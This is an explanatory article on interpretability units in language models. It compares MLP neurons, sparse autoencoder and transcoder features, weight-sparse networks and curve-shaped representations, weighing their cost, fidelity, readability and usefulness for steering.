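$$\hat y = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

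Each feature in a transcoder has an input direction and an output direction, much like a neuron. Researchers can therefore compute connection strengths between features as they do between neurons, which makes transcoders convenient for tracing circuits.

In ordinary models the right features are unknown, so nobody can check whether an SAE or a transcoder has found them. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem by using a five-layer model, trained on children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. The output of each MLP block is then a sum of eight known vectors. The paper trains an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, gives both the correct number of features and the correct $K$, and compares each neuron's real output vector with the closest learned direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the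 SAE, where 1 would be a perfect match and random directions would reach roughly 0.23. Even the transcoder's score corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the test used a tiny model and settings that nobody could know in advance for a real one.

### What learned features cost and where they fail

Learned features can require more parameters than the model they are used to explain. A transcoder with 262,144 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 1.3 billion weights, 17 times as many as the MLP block it approximates. Transcoders of this size for all 34 layers would have about 46 billion weights in total, compared with roughly 4 billion in the model itself.

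These methods still leave some of the computation unexplained. In one public transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an error equal to 15% of the variation in the MLP output. Researchers can add the error back so that the model behaves normally, but then part of every answer comes from a vector that nobody has described. The cause of a rare mistake may well be in that vector.

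Training an autoencoder to use few features can also distort them. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" along two directions at right angles, and the word "snake" activates both with a strength of 1. Explaining the word with two separate features would incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. But if the autoencoder tilts its "snake" feature to point halfway between the two directions, that feature alone explains the word with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "snake", although it does on other words that start with S, a problem called absorption. If an engineer switched off the "starts with S" feature, the model would still handle "snake" as before. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary (the full set of learned features) replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, such as "red", "blue" and "green" instead of "colour". So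 the number of features behind a behaviour depends partly on the chosen dictionary size. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't find either problem in their transcoders by default, but some of their changes to the training could cause them.

A more basic worry is that features can look meaningful when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them. In many settings, especially with the larger models, its judgments were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models. Accuracy fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new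 random vector every time it appeared.

The likely reason is that a random network's activations still preserve information about which word it is reading. An SAE can find a feature for "cat" in such a network, and "the word cat" is an excellent description of it. A good description score is therefore no evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, and the same caution applies to scores for neurons. The result doesn't rule out that SAEs find something real in trained models. In later layers, the features of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those of random models mostly responded to one or a few, a difference the scores did not capture.

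Tests of whether SAEs are useful also gave discouraging results in 2025. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a study in which SAEs did no better than logistic regression on 113 detection tasks, such as recognising sentiment or toxic language. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and then gave basic SAE research lower priority. On AxBench, the benchmark that Ernst and colleagues later used, prompting was the best way to steer a model, and SAEs weren't competitive with simple methods at either steering or detection.

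In these tests, researchers used SAEs to find concepts for which they already had the labelled examples that a probe needs. An SAE needs no labels, so it might still be useful when nobody knows what to look for. But someone who has noticed a particular fault can usually collect examples of it and train a probe, which takes less compute and is probably better.

Anthropic found the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logical model whose real circuits are known to show that such a transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. In a language model, that would be like learning a direct link from Dallas to Austin and hiding Texas. Anthropic's transcoder did find Texas,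 so the failure isn't inevitable, but a missing middle step in a circuit found this way is weak evidence that the model skips it.

### How many transcoder features are neurons

If neurons were useless units for analysing a network, we'd expect a transcoder to learn features quite different from them. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in October 2026 on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

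To compare a feature with a gated neuron, they first had to give the neuron a single input direction, although it has two lists of incoming weights. When the gate is well open, the neuron's activation is close to a plain product, which one can rewrite as

$$(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = \tfrac14\Big[\big((g_i+u_i)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((g_i-u_i)\cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

The sum $g_i + u_i$ therefore drives the positive pole and the difference drives the negative one. A feature counted as a match for a neuron if its input direction had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with either the sum or the difference, and its output direction had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the neuron's output vector. Some analyses used 0.7 instead. Similarities this high are far above what chance would produce in a space with more than a thousand dimensions.

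For one family of transcoders, at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model and with the threshold of 0.6, the shares were:

| Model | Share of features that match a neuron | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Most features don't match a neuron, but the ones that do are active far more often. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, matching features made up 14–59% of activations in the second half of the layers, depending on the transcoder, and usually a smaller share in the first half.

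The matched features also seem to account for much of the block's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how a small change in the block's input changes its output, and compared this with the same measurement for the transcoder. The similarity was about 0.3 with all the features or with only the matched ones, and about 0.05 with only the others. In a test on addition in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the matched features cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

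When the team trained a second TopK transcoder that differed only in its random starting weights, only about 22,000 of roughly a million features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B reappeared, and nearly half of those matched neurons. Many unmatched features had barely moved from their random starting directions. Starting the encoder from neuron directions instead raised the share of features with an input similarity above 0.5 from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Evidently, very different sets of features can reconstruct a block about equally well, so we can't tell from good reconstruction which set the model uses.

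However, that result depends on the kind of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder, where each feature has its own learned threshold, about 67,000 of 262,000 features reappeared, and only about 13,000 of these matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the rest are, so it's too early to conclude that the stable part of a transcoder is just a copy of the neurons.

Transcoders had some clear advantages over neurons. They reconstructed the MLP output more accurately than a model reduced to its strongest neurons, their features stayed readable at weaker activations, and they had dedicated features for phrases such as "social security". They also had features for "red" alone, which combined two to four of the neurons that respond to it. On the 113 detection tasks, though, neurons did better. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single neuron pole beat the best transcoder feature on 79 or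 80 tasks, depending on the transcoder, and lost on 15.

The trained correction may help explain why the reduced model matches the original's predictions more closely, since the researchers fitted the correction partly for that purpose. Still, these results, together with Arora and colleagues' finding that neuron circuits can be as sparse as SAE circuits, weaken the main argument for replacing neurons before trying to study them.

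### Networks with most of their weights at zero

Another approach is to train a new model that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

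They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still chose well when the activity of every other part of the model was replaced with its average. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so it was necessary as well as sufficient for the task.

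A person can follow every step of the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find where the string opened, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal selects the matching mark.

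A circuit for closing lists gave a better test of understanding. Python needs one closing bracket at the end of a flat list and two at the end of a nested one. The model estimates the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If this is right, it should make mistakes on long lists. In a simplified example, two open brackets among 100 tokens average 0.02, while one among ten averages 0.1, so a long nested list gives a weaker signal than a short flat one. The model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also caused mistakes by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. In this case, knowing the mechanism let people predict mistakes on new inputs, which is useful for debugging.

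Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the search could also find circuits the model doesn't really use. In one nonsense task, the model had to write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned it. For comparison, the circuit for choosing the right pronoun had about ten nodes.

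In another test, the model had to pick "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with a man and a woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gives the right answer. Many of the resulting circuits evidently used that shortcut, because they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right in 81% of those cases. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits but also gave much larger ones in Drori's models. The criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training, and it doesn't affect the predictions about brackets because they came true in the full model.

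The bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* suggests that larger models could be both capable and interpretable, since enlarging a sparse model improved the trade-off between the two. The research paper is more cautious and says such models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the best dense ones. When Barez and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026, it was still difficult to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion.

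Researchers have tried several ways round this. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, and translating the change, made the dense model much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit for colons had a weaker effect. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, skip the new model and rewrite an existing weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

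$$W \approx AB$$

Each coordinate between $A$ and $B$ becomes a unit with few incoming and outgoing connections. The method matched transcoders' accuracy with less than 1% of the data, and it worked on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B and on all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. Its circuits had fewer connections than the transcoders' circuits, but it's unclear from this whether people can read the units as easily.

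*Sparse Transformer* limits how many neurons can be active instead of how many weights exist. In a test where a language model used a neuron's description to tell active from inactive examples, its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. To match the dense model's text prediction, its MLP blocks needed eight times as many neurons. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required blocks only about 2.3 times as wide, but this result comes from five-layer models of children's stories.

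### Concepts that lie on curves

Everything so far assumes that a concept has a direction, and that moving further along it means more of the concept. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that many concepts don't work like this. Language models arrange the months in a loop, for example, because December is next to January.

Suppose the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. A straight line from January to July passes through the centre, which is equally far from every month and represents none of them. The midpoint of a straight line from January to April also falls inside the circle, 0.71 from the centre. Following the circle from January to April would instead pass through February and March.

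Goodfire compared two ways of changing the activations of a small model that predicts the next image of a car driving in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car form a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image rolled smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved them in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled on the way. Some straight paths crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the corresponding position.

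Single-neuron steering also moves the residual stream in a straight line, which might be one reason large doses break a model's output. The car model is only limited evidence for this, because it is tiny and its curve represents a single known quantity.

SAEs can hide a curve by splitting it across many features. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 SAE features that reconstruct it have labels such as "words beginning with 'Hor'" and "human evolutionary history", which don't suggest any connection to rhyme.

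Neurons can divide a curve in a similar way. When Gemma 3 4B tracks how far it is through a line of text, different neurons respond at different distances. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that seven of the eight clearest transcoder features for this each followed one neuron. "Active about 40 characters into the line" may be an accurate description of such a neuron, but it omits that the neuron belongs to a series. An engineer who wanted to change the model's estimate of the distance would have to adjust the series together.

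### Choosing between the units

| Unit | Extra cost | Fidelity to the original model | Readability | Use for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | None to obtain; a few cents each to describe | Exact | Often clear at strong activations, less so at weak ones | One neuron can shift some behaviours; reducing false answers mostly failed |
| SAE and transcoder features | A second network, often larger than the block it imitates | Approximate, with an unexplained error | Better across the whole range, but can split or absorb meanings | SAEs lost to simpler methods in 2025 tests |
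| Neurons of a weight-sparse network | 100–1,000 times the computing power | Exact for the new model, approximate for an existing one | Very good on simple tasks | Predicted mistakes on new inputs; early success in editing a dense model |
| Curves | Someone has to find and fit each curve | Depends on the fit | Good when the concept has a natural order | Smooth control in a small model of a car |

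Neurons are the sensible place to start when changing an existing model, because they require the fewest resources and editing them changes the model itself rather than an imitation of it. A weight-sparse network makes more sense for a small component that people must be able to check in full, if they have the resources for it.

Neurons and learned features may also work better together. In the translation of "red", the contexts in which a transcoder feature and its neuron were both active formed a clear group, separate from the neuron's unrelated uses. An engineer could therefore change the neuron's activation only when the feature is also active. The feature would serve as the separate detector needed to steer a mixed neuron, though Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't try this.
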